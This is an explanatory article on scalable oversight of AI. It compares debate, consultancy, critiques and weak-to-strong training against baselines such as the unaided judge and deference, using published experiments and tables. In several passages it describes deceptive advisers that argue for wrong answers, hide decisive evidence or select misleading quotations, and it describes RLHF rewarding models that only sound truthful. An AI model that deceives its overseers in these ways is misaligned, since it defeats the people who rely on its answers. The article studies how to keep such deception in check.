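# What counts as success for an AI oversight protocol, and which baselines it must beat

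## Oversight protocols and the scores they are compared with

An AI oversight protocol is a fixed procedure in which a weaker judge, with help from AI, evaluates or supervises a stronger model. The judge can be a person or a less capable AI model standing in for one. Research on these protocols is called scalable oversight because it aims for supervision that keeps working as the supervised systems improve. The best-known protocol is debate, in which two AI models argue before the judge, usually for opposing answers.

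Oversight protocols are needed because of how developers train AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training makes the highly rated kinds of output more frequent. This works as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how well people can do this. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, such as labelling a picture. They cannot demonstrate others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise success. Answers are harder still to judge when their flaws are too subtle for a person to find without help. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's instructions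 or is safe to run.

Raters in that position still give ratings that reward whatever looks right to them. RLHF would then train models to sound truthful without necessarily being truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warned in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Replacing the human rater with an AI judge does not remove the problem. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think it natural that developers would use a previous-generation model to judge the next one during training, which makes the judge weaker by design than the model it supervises.

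If nobody can check the strong model's answers, nobody can check the judge's verdicts either, so experimenters test protocols on questions whose answers they already have and withhold those answers from the judge. This design goes back to "sandwiching", which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The experimenter picks a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts grade the results only at the end. In their own trial, Bowman and colleagues used the answer keys of existing tests instead of expert graders, and later debate experiments have mostly done the same.

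These known answers, called the ground truth, are used for scoring. In their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues used competition-style mathematics and kept the reference answers out of training, except in one comparison run, because they reasoned that anyone who had such answers for a real task would train on them. But the tasks where they say oversight matters most include open-ended research and summarising long documents, which have no answer key. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, concede that a protocol that does well in such experiments may do well only on tasks that have a ground truth.

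### Four protocols

In debate, as Irving and colleagues defined it, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements in a zero-sum game, and a judge picks the winner. The argument for debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Most experiments simplify the opening by assigning the two debaters opposite answers.

In consultancy, a single AI argues to the judge for one answer and usually takes the judge's questions. In assigned consultancy, the experimenter chooses the answer, which is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the AI chooses the answer. Michael and colleagues introduced the assigned form as a baseline for debate, but consultancy in general is also how people use chatbots. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that the overseer of a deployed system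 is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

A critique is a written account of an answer's flaws, which the judge reads alongside the answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to write critiques of summaries. A typical critique in their data is that a story summary omits the fact that the story is set in a video game. The method assumes that checking a critique is easier than evaluating the answer from scratch, much as confirming a reported bug is easier than finding it.

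Weak-to-strong training uses labels instead of arguments. The weaker party labels a set of examples, and the experimenter trains the strong model on those labels, errors included. The experimenter hopes that the strong model already has the relevant knowledge and that rough labels will bring it out, so that the model outperforms its supervisor instead of copying the supervisor's mistakes.

### Information gaps and ability gaps

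An experiment on oversight needs a judge weaker than the model, and how the experimenter weakens the judge affects what the result can show. One way is to create an information gap by withholding a text or tool from the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave the debaters a science-fiction story and asked the judges questions about it. The judges were as capable as the debaters, except that they could read only the debaters' arguments and the passages they quoted. Sudhir and colleagues gave the debaters, but not the judge, a calculator for school arithmetic problems.

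An ability gap is a difference in skill between a judge and the model it judges when both see the same material. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, showed the judge the full problem and the strong model's proposed answer, and measured the gap on the task itself. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% alone, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, measured the gap less directly, inferring it from public benchmark rankings, which they call a limited measure.

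With an information gap, a judge working alone has little evidence to use. Michael and colleagues asked their judges for a probability before each debate about an unseen story, and in 91% of the debates the opening estimate lay between 45% and 55%. Almost any genuine quotation from the story helps such a judge. An improvement over the unaided judge therefore shows that evidence reached the judge, but it is weaker evidence that the judge can follow an argument too difficult for them to work out alone. With an ability gap, the judge already has all the material, so an improvement has to come from something the strong model noticed or explained.

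Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate clearly helped most judges when an article was hidden from them, but helped little or not at all when nothing was hidden. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, conclude that an information gap is a poor substitute for an ability gap, since a judge with all the relevant knowledge can still believe a lie that is too sophisticated for them to detect. That seems right, but people supervising very capable models will probably lack both facts and skill, so experiments with hidden texts are still relevant to part of the problem.

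### The reference scores

Studies report a protocol's accuracy next to one or more of four other scores.

The unaided judge answers without help from the strong model. Khan and colleagues call this the naive judge, and in 2024 Kenton and colleagues called it direct question answering. Uplift is the judge's accuracy under the protocol minus the unaided judge's accuracy. Experimenters subtract the unaided score because a judge may already know some answers, and an AI judge may have been trained on the test questions. They can measure the unaided score in a separate run or by asking the same judges before and after the protocol. Carro and colleagues asked each person for a verdict before and after the debate, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, an uplift of 16.3 points. They had arranged for about half of their judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. The low starting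 score is therefore partly a result of the design, and a different mix of judges could have produced a different uplift from the same debates.

Debate is compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge, to measure what a second, opposing adviser adds. How hard consultancy is to beat depends on who chooses the adviser's answer. In assigned consultancy, the experimenter chooses it and makes it wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50%. In open consultancy, the adviser is a strong model that chooses its own answer, so a judge who always believes it gets the same score as the model.

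That last figure is the deference baseline, the accuracy the judge would get by always accepting the strong model's answer. It equals the strong model's own accuracy, so it needs no extra experiment. In the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the strong model, Gemini Pro 1.5, chose the right answer on 88% of questions about a hidden article, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of questions with images. Sudhir and colleagues describe a mock protocol, OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. They argue that with a truthful enough model and a weak enough judge, OpenTrust would beat any real protocol on accuracy while providing no oversight. The deference baseline can thus be hard to beat, but always deferring is useless as oversight because the judge would also accept every falsehood.

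The ceiling is the best score the set-up can be expected to allow, and studies set it in different ways. With an information gap, the experimenter can give the judge the missing text. In the study by Khan and colleagues, AI judges that had the story reached 92.5%, against 75.6% for those that saw a debate but not the story. In training experiments, the ceiling is the score of a strong model trained on ground truth. Weak-to-strong studies call this the strong ceiling and use it to calculate performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance from the weak supervisor's score to the ceiling that the training covers. With an ability gap and no training, the experimenter has nothing comparable to give the judge. Cotra's design would have used human experts to set the ceiling, while studies that grade with answer keys instead have only 100% as an upper mark.

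### Three standards of success

The least demanding criterion is that the protocol beats the unaided judge, meaning that uplift is positive. Even this can be hard to meet. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues wrote that it would be strong evidence in favour of debate if it did significantly better than the unaided judge, but in their own results debate had a clear advantage only on the tasks with a hidden article.

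A stricter criterion requires the judge's verdicts to be at least as accurate as the strong model's own answers. In a study by Bowman and colleagues, participants who could question an unreliable AI assistant by chat scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Those results date from 2022, when the assistant still made frequent mistakes on the questions.

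By the remaining criterion, a protocol succeeds if its training signal, meaning the rewards or labels that developers use to change the strong model, makes that model better. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues gave training as a major reason for studying debate and described judge accuracy without training as a proxy. The proxy may fail because experimenters measure accuracy on a model that is not changing, whereas a model in training learns what its judge rewards, including the judge's mistakes. Sudhir and colleagues distinguish between a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy and a check that catches a false statement when the model makes it. A protocol could be good at either without being good at the other.

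A result can meet one of these criteria and fail another. In an invented example, a judge and a strong model answer 1,000 questions, each with two possible answers. The judge alone gets 60% right and the model gets 88% right. Under a protocol such as debate, the judge sides with the model on 90% of the questions the model gets right and overrules it on 50% of the questions it gets wrong. Because each question has only two possible answers, the judge is right whenever it overrules a wrong answer.

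| | Strong model right (880 questions) | Strong model wrong (120 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sides with the model | 792 correct verdicts | 60 wrong verdicts |
| Judge overrules the model | 88 wrong verdicts | 60 correct verdicts |

The judge reaches 792 + 60 = 852 correct verdicts, an accuracy of 85.2%, which is 25.2 points above the unaided judge and 2.8 points below the strong model. The protocol would look like a large success in a study that reported only the unaided judge, but slightly worse than no oversight in one that reported only the deference baseline. It would beat the strong model only if the judge overruled the model correctly more often than mistakenly. If the same verdicts were used as rewards, the model would be rewarded for 60 wrong answers.

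Published results can be just as ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues took expert-level multiple-choice questions and kept those on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. On average, weak judges scored 19.6% alone, 49.2% with a debate between the two models, and 57.0% when each model argued its case separately. Jiang and colleagues' own protocol, in which the models discuss their disagreement and may change their answers, reached 62.1%. Debate therefore gave the judges an uplift of 29.6 points, but the more accurate model of each pair averaged 64.6% working alone, so always accepting its answer would have beaten every protocol on the overall average. Tossing a coin between the two models' answers would score 50%, slightly more than debate, because one of them was right on every question. Much of debate's uplift could have come from narrowing the options to two, which can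 be done without any argument.

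## Beating the judge working alone

Every oversight protocol requires the strong model to produce arguments and the judge to read them, and persuasive arguments can lead a judge to give up a correct answer. If the judge's verdicts are no more accurate afterwards, the developer could have skipped the protocol and asked the judge directly. Positive uplift is therefore the minimum standard. Kenton and colleagues reasoned similarly in 2024. Their direct-answering baseline used only the weak judge model, so a protocol that adds a stronger model ought to improve on it.

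Uplift is the share of all verdicts that a protocol changes from wrong to right, minus the share it changes from right to wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 before and after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o. Among participants with mainstream views of the disease, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1%, an uplift of 6.9 points. These participants abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of sessions, so they must have corrected a wrong one in 15.5%.

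Accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, but a developer may care more about one. Elasky and colleagues argue that endorsing a wrong answer is the worse mistake in training, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. A protocol with no uplift in accuracy could still be worth having if it replaced harmful errors with milder ones. A judge that gives the same verdict every time can also have high accuracy if that verdict happens to be right for most of the answers. To address this second problem, Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1, which averages a score for identifying correct answers and a score for identifying incorrect ones, so a judge that never varies its verdict does badly.

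### What the unaided judge may use

An "unaided" judge works without the strong model's help, but the experimenter still has to choose the judge's reading material, time limit and tools, and each choice changes the baseline.

The list of possible answers affects a judge's accuracy, as in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, where debate cut the options to two. So does seeing a proposed answer, because checking an answer is easier than finding one. In the code and logic experiments of Elasky and colleagues, the models that served as debaters solved 60–74% of the tasks on their own, but were 76–91% accurate when judging whether a proposed answer was right. A study that compared verdicts after a debate with the judge's solo solve rate would therefore report a large uplift even if the arguments had no effect. Elasky and colleagues avoid this by showing the lone judge both the problem and the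 proposed answer.

Effort is harder to equalise. *VeRA* (2026), a paper on producing verified reasoning problems, compares a debate system with a single GPT-5.2 judge on 195 candidate answers. Over three runs, the single judge classified about 73% of the answers correctly and the debate system about 88%. The single judge accepted an average of 24.7 wrong answers per run, and the debate system accepted 3.0. But the debate system could make up to 25 model calls per answer while the single judge made one, so the gain reflects the larger budget as well as the exchange of arguments. The single judge was also a weak baseline. Only 58 of the 195 answers were correct, so rejecting every answer would have scored 70.3%.

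A closer match would be a lone judge that answers 25 times and takes a majority vote. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Huang and colleagues that debate among models improved reasoning no more than majority voting did with the same number of responses. The finding does not transfer directly, because those models were debating to improve their own answers rather than to inform a weaker judge, but it is a reason to include the majority-vote control.

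A judge working alone may also lack tools that people would have in practice. Sudhir and colleagues denied their judge a calculator, which anyone checking arithmetic outside the experiment would have. Rahman and colleagues gave the debaters reference sources for each COVID-19 claim, but the judges gave their opening verdicts without those sources. A person who doubted such a claim at home could look it up.

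The fairest baseline is the overseer working without the protocol, with their usual documents and tools and as much time or computing power as the protocol would have used. Most experiments compare debate with a weaker judge than this.

### Evidence that the debaters select

The first debate experiment controlled for the amount of evidence. Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from only four or six randomly chosen pixels of the pen stroke. In the debate, two agents saw the full image, and one of them had to claim a false digit. They took turns revealing one pixel each, which they chose by testing thousands of possible continuations of the debate against the judge. They could not misreport a pixel, but the liar could pick misleading ones.

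In the main version, both agents committed to a digit at the start, and the judge decided which claim fitted the pixels better. In a harder version, the liar did not have to commit and won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

| Pixels shown | Judge with random pixels | Debate, liar not committed | Debate, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

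Random pixels are a better baseline than no pixels, because a judge with no pixels could only guess among ten digits, and any help would look impressive by comparison. Both judges see the same number of pixels, so the comparison isolates the effect of having opponents choose them. With commitment, this raises the judge's accuracy by 37.0 points for four pixels and 29.5 for six.

Commitment helped the honest agent in Irving and colleagues' experiment because the agent knew which lie to refute and could choose pixels that ruled out that digit. The gain did not come just from narrowing the choice to two digits, as in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. If the pixels had been the same in every game, the true digit would have had to outrank all nine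 others, which is the test the judge faces alone.

The agents' only advantage over the judge was that they could see the picture. Irving and colleagues said that the experiment replaced "thinks better" with "knows more".

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested the idea on people, with text instead of pixels and human writers instead of AI debaters. Their questions came from a draft of QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 words, mostly science-fiction stories. The writers read a passage and wrote a short argument for an assigned answer, which was correct about half the time, with one to three quoted snippets as evidence. The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds to choose between two answers, during which they could search the passage.

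Judges answered some questions with the passage alone, some with the passage and both sides' snippets, and some with the passage, the snippets and the arguments. They were least accurate with the passage alone and most accurate with the passage and snippets, so adding the arguments brought no further improvement.

Whether this counts as a failure of debate depends on the baseline. Judges who had the snippets and arguments did better than judges who had only the passage. Parrish and colleagues used the snippets alone as their baseline and found that adding the arguments didn't help, which is the result in the paper's title. But the advocates had chosen those snippets, and in later debate experiments on the same kind of question, quotation counts as part of the debate, so by that standard the 2022 debates helped.

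Time pressure probably was not decisive, although judges with arguments had more to get through in 90 seconds. The median judge took 57 seconds with arguments and 54 without them, and in pilot runs, time limits between 60 and 120 seconds made almost no difference to performance.

A follow-up addressed another possible weakness, that the two arguments did not respond to each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, added written counter-arguments, raised the limit to five minutes per judgment and kept only the better half of a pool of 32 judges. Judges could also abstain. They were right on 74.8% of the questions and wrong on 17.5% with the passage and snippets alone, and right on 72.2% and wrong on 20.7% when they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments. When abstaining paid better unless they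 were at least 75% sure, they were right on 66.7% and wrong on 13.7% without arguments, and right on 64.7% and wrong on 13.3% with them. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The lone judge in these two studies is perhaps the fairest in the debate literature. The judge could consult the source, had limited time like any real overseer, and saw the same quotations as the debate judge. The debate arguments provided no measurable benefit over that lone judge.

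In 2023 Michael and colleagues found that debate did help people with QuALITY questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists the reasons they gave for the different outcome: their debates ran until the judge was ready to stop, the judge could ask questions, and the judge could not read the story at all. Later experiments are evidence against the first two. Khan and colleagues found that debates where the judge could ask questions were no better than ordinary ones, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round of argument and three. These results are not conclusive, because the debaters were AI models and not the skilled people Michael and colleagues employed. Still, the judge's lack of access to the story looks like the most likely explanation.

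### Removing the text altogether

Khan and colleagues also withheld the whole story from the judges. They used GPT-4-Turbo for the debaters and kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly. Each question came with the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The debate lasted three rounds and at most 900 words. A tool checked quotations against the story and marked those that matched as verified, and the judges were told to trust only verified quotations. As with the pixels, a debater could select evidence misleadingly but could not invent it.

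The study compared debate with a lower baseline, the naive judge, who saw only the question and the two answers, and an upper baseline, an "expert" judge, who could read the whole story.

| | Naive judge | Judge with debate | Expert judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges | 48% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human judges | 60% | 88% | 89%, from an earlier study |

Debate raised the accuracy of both AI and human judges by 28 points. That is a little over three-fifths of the gap between naive and expert accuracy for the AI judges, and apparently nearly all of it for the human judges. But Khan and colleagues did not test human experts. They took the 89% expert figure from the QuALITY paper, which measured it on a less strictly filtered set of questions, and they expected the true figure for their own questions to be higher. If it were 100%, debate would have closed 70% of the gap for human judges instead of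 97%.

An uplift of 28 points was by far the best result for debate on reading questions up to that time. However, the AI judges did no better than chance when working alone.

### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden article

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the result held outside QuALITY. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and reduced every question to two possible answers. Three tasks had an article that the debaters could read and the judge could not: QuALITY, a set of yes-or-no questions on short texts, and a set of graduate-level science questions whose written explanations served as the article. Five tasks had text questions and no hidden article. They covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, school mathematics, formal logic, and the same graduate-level science questions without the explanations. The ninth task used college-level questions with images, which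 the judge could also see.

Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters. For each turn, it wrote four drafts and used the one it rated most persuasive. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. These early-2024 models are far behind those in use now.

| Judge | Article hidden: debate against answering without the article | Article hidden: debate against answering with the article | Text questions, nothing hidden: debate against answering directly |
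|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Worse | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | Worse | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse | Worse |

On the tasks with a hidden article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, as Khan and colleagues would have predicted. But every judge, including Gemma 7B, did best when it was given the article. Kenton and colleagues concluded that "information is best used directly, even by a weak model". On these tasks, an overseer who could be given the article would have done better with it than with a debate about it.

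When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate's advantage mostly disappeared. On the image questions, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly (p = 0.11).

Kenton and colleagues set aside two of the four judges when they interpreted the text results. They thought Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, which does not test weak oversight. The second exclusion has some theoretical support. Jiang and colleagues prove, within their model, that at least one adviser must be more capable than the judge for advice to be guaranteed never to harm the judge and sometimes to help. So a judge as strong as the debaters has no particular reason to do better with a debate than alone, and it can easily do worse, because one side in every debate argues as persuasively as it can for the wrong answer.

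This leaves GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, and the evidence from them is thin. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two procedures were equally good. The simplest correction for testing two judges lowers the usual threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, and GPT-3.5's p-value of 0.037 is above that. The result for Gemini Pro 1.0 does not show that debate was useless, because a true gain of two or three points could easily go undetected with 640 text questions. Kenton and colleagues report "small or no benefit", which is about as much as the data can support.

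Kenton and colleagues defended debate by pointing to how chat models are trained. Developers train these models largely on conversations in which a user asks a question and expects an answer, and they choose among training methods using benchmarks in the same format. A judge working alone is therefore doing a task it was heavily trained on, while the judge of a debate faces an unfamiliar one. The researchers suspected that a limited amount of training in judging debates might produce an improvement over direct answering.

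The reply is reasonable, since anyone using debate for real supervision could train the judge first. But some of Kenton and colleagues' own results fit it poorly. Giving the judges up to six worked examples brought no significant improvement, which would be surprising if the format were merely unfamiliar. Asking judges to reason step by step before the verdict made no difference or made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues guessed that weak judges who work through a problem themselves then ignore better reasoning from the debaters. If that is right, the judges have trouble deciding when to trust someone else's argument over their own, and learning this may take more practice than getting used to the format.

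### Why hidden text inflates uplift

Withholding the text from the judge lowers its unaided score without changing the debate. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, an AI judge working alone scored 48% without the story and 92.5% with it, a difference of 44.5 points. Debate recovered about 28 of those points. A single number for uplift therefore combines the value of the quotations as evidence with the value of having two sides argue over them.

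Researchers can separate the effect of the quotations from that of the arguments by giving the lone judge the same quotations without the arguments. Parrish and colleagues did this in 2022 and found that the quotations accounted for all of the gain. Every judge in their study could also see the passage, so the result may not hold for judges who see only quotations and might need the arguments to understand why a quoted line matters. Elasky and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the wider pattern that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the passage. They suggest that some of the advantage came from finding evidence rather than from better checking.

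A judge who has the text but too little time is a more realistic baseline than the naive judge, who has no text. Irving and colleagues proposed debate partly for questions too large for a human to take in, such as which article is the best on the whole internet, where the debaters would reveal only the relevant parts. That might justify hiding the text, since nobody supervising a model that has read ten thousand documents can read them all. But such a person can usually open some of the documents, search them and spend an afternoon on it. Uplift measured against the naive judge is therefore best read as an upper limit on what debate would add for an overseer who can look things up.

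### Tests since 2025

More recent studies have mostly dropped the hidden story. Their results are mixed, and much of the variation comes from how each study sets its baseline.

Rahman and colleagues found that debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both for people with sceptical views of COVID-19 science and for people with mainstream views. Across both groups, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debate sessions. Debate helped unsure judges most, correcting 61.5% of the wrong answers among those who began with a confidence of 40% or less, compared with 33.3% among those who began above 70%. The debaters still had sources that the judges lacked, and this modest information gap may explain some of the uplift.

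Carro and colleagues hid no information and used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, on little-known scientific and technological developments. Their human judges' accuracy rose by 16.3 points to 57.6%, which is still modest for a choice between two statements. Rethinking alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because participants who heard only one adviser also got a second attempt and their accuracy did not improve. To see whether people had learned something general, Carro and colleagues also asked some of them after the debate about a different claim on the same topic. Accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% before, but the result was not significantly better than chance.

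The AI judges in the same study show how much the result can depend on the baseline. Carro and colleagues had five commercial models judge the claims both as they normally would and with an instruction that gave them a general belief about the topic. The belief was true for half of the judges and false for the other half, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%.

| AI judge | Alone → after debate, no assigned belief | Uplift | Alone → after debate, assigned belief | Uplift |
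|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% → 90.40% | +5.55 | 51.51% → 52.52% | +1.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% → 95.96% | +3.03 | 52.52% → 53.79% | +1.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% → 91.33% | −0.51 | 50.25% → 60.10% | +9.85 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% → 84.85% | −1.51 | 53.79% → 60.86% | +7.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% → 78.95% | −6.31 | 52.27% → 50.75% | −1.52 |

With the same debates and questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest uplift in the table when it was assigned a belief and a slightly negative one when it wasn't. But its final accuracy was about 31 points lower with the assigned belief, since debate had made up for part of the handicap that the experimenters had imposed with that belief. Only three of the ten changes were statistically significant: the gains for GPT-5.2 without an assigned belief, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o with one.

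High starting scores also leave little to correct. A judge that is right 90% of the time makes 10 errors in every 100 verdicts. If a debate corrects half of them, it adds 5 points, but it loses that gain if it also spoils 5 of the 90 correct verdicts. This may partly explain why people, who started at 41.3%, gained more than the commercial models. It does not explain why the small open model Gemma-3-4B, which had plenty of room to improve, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Kenton and colleagues had seen the same thing with their weakest judge two years earlier.

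In the research note *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) found little to no benefit from debate over a judge working alone.

Elasky and colleagues offer the most specific account of when a lone judge can be beaten. In their debate protocol, one model proposes an answer and a critic, free to agree or disagree, comments on it. They tested five pairs of strong and weak models on programming problems and grid puzzles. Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic, working on its own, was better than the lone judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two pairs the critic was no better than the judge, and debate had no effect. The judges in those two pairs also did less checking when a critic was present. In the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself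 67–82% of the time without a critic and 16–31% of the time with one. The experiment covered only five pairs, and the critic's advantage and the judge's checking changed together, so it cannot show which matters more.

In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's own. This could happen because the judge checked the critic's claims and found them sound, or because the judge just agreed with the critic. The paper favours the first explanation, because these judges usually did their own derivations. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post on the same line of work, leans towards the second and describes the judge's behaviour as probably "just rubber stamping". Uplift cannot distinguish between the two, because a judge who always defers to a better-informed model will also beat the judge working alone.

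## Beating a single adviser

A debate gives the judge some of the strong model's knowledge and an opponent who disputes the model's claims. A lone judge has neither, so uplift measures their combined effect. Consultancy separates the two effects because the judge still hears from the strong model, but nobody contradicts it.

When Michael and colleagues introduced assigned consultancy in 2023, they also meant it to represent the worst case of ordinary human feedback. It deliberately produces the kind of deception that RLHF can cause by accident, for example by rewarding a model for agreeing with the rater.

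### The 2023 experiment

The main advisers in this study were people. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 participants, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, to serve as both advisers and judges. They used questions from the hardest part of QuALITY, which most readers got wrong when they had 45 seconds to look at the story but all got right with unlimited time. The advisers could read the story, but the judge could not.

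In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation. A consultant's limits were twice as high, so the judge could receive the same amount of text per round under either protocol. After each round, the judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer, and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who gave the two answers equal probability at the start would score −1.

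| Advisers and protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human advisers, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debates than in consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were also about two-thirds as long and used 61% as much quotation. Consultancy looks even worse on the judges' own score. Its average of −1.24 is lower than the −1 a judge would get by declaring a tie at the start, and the penalty for extra rounds explains at most 0.2 points of the difference. Judges of human consultancies were right about three-quarters of the time, but they were overconfident, and the logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

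Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues reviewed the wrong verdicts, roughly 25 each for consultancy and debate. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a consultant who was hiding it. An opposing debater would have had a strong reason to quote it. In 46% of the debate errors, the honest debater had not made good use of the available evidence, and in 33% the judge had stopped too early. The researchers expect debate to improve with more skilled advisers, because honest debaters would miss less, and consultancy to get worse, because dishonest consultants would hide more.

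The GPT-4 results fit this expectation only loosely. Debate had no advantage over consultancy with GPT-4, which was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right in 87% of the consultancy sessions where it defended a wrong answer and only 74% of those where it defended the right one. With human advisers instead of GPT-4, accuracy was higher in debate (84% versus 78%) and lower in consultancy (74% versus 80%). Neither difference was statistically significant, and GPT-4 also quoted far less of the story than people did.

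Human debate's lead over consultancy is also uncertain because the judges had more practice with debates. The researchers added consultancy in June 2023, four months after they started collecting debates. The lead remained barely significant (p = 0.049) after a correction for differences between judges, but that correction does not account for practice.

Khan and colleagues found the same gap a year later, which is a stronger reason to believe the result. Their human judges scored 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy under the same word limit. In 2026, Carro and colleagues reported final accuracies of 57.6% with debate and 48.75% with a single adviser. That gap of about nine points is similar, but it could easily be chance, since the study split 507 participants among five conditions. The debate group also had more mistakes to correct, since it started at 41.3% accuracy and the single-adviser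 group started at 51.25%.

### Why assigned consultancy is easy to beat

All three of these studies used assigned consultancy. To see how much this matters, suppose that the adviser is right with probability *q*, and that the judge accepts its answer with probability *a* when it is right and *b* when it is wrong. With only two possible answers, a judge who rejects a wrong one picks the right one, so

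accuracy = *qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*).

In assigned consultancy, *q* is ½ by design, so the formula becomes ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2. A judge who always believes the consultant has *a* = *b* = 1 and scores 50%. In open consultancy, *q* is the strong model's own accuracy, so the same judge scores *q*.

The table below applies the formula to three invented judges and a model that is right 88% of the time when it chooses its own answer. The discerning judge's acceptance rates roughly match those in the human consultancies of 2023.

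| Judge | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Accuracy, assigned consultancy | Accuracy, open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 100% | 100% | 50% | 88% |
| Credulous | 94% | 86% | 54% | 84.4% |
| Discerning | 88% | 40% | 74% | 84.6% |

The credulous judge, who believes everything, does worst in assigned consultancy and best in open consultancy. The discerning judge beats the credulous one by 20 points when the experimenter assigns the answers, but by almost nothing when the model chooses them. If the discerning judge reached 84% with debate, debate would beat assigned consultancy by ten points and tie with open consultancy. This calculation assumes that the judge's acceptance rates stay the same when the adviser chooses the answer. They might change, since a model may choose the falsehoods that are easiest to defend.

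Sudhir and colleagues consider consultancy an especially weak baseline. But the even split between correct and incorrect advice is useful. A judge who always trusts the adviser scores 50%, as does one who always distrusts it, so any higher score means that the judge could tell good advice from bad. Accuracy in open consultancy cannot show this by itself, because a judge can score well simply by trusting a good model.

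### Letting the adviser choose

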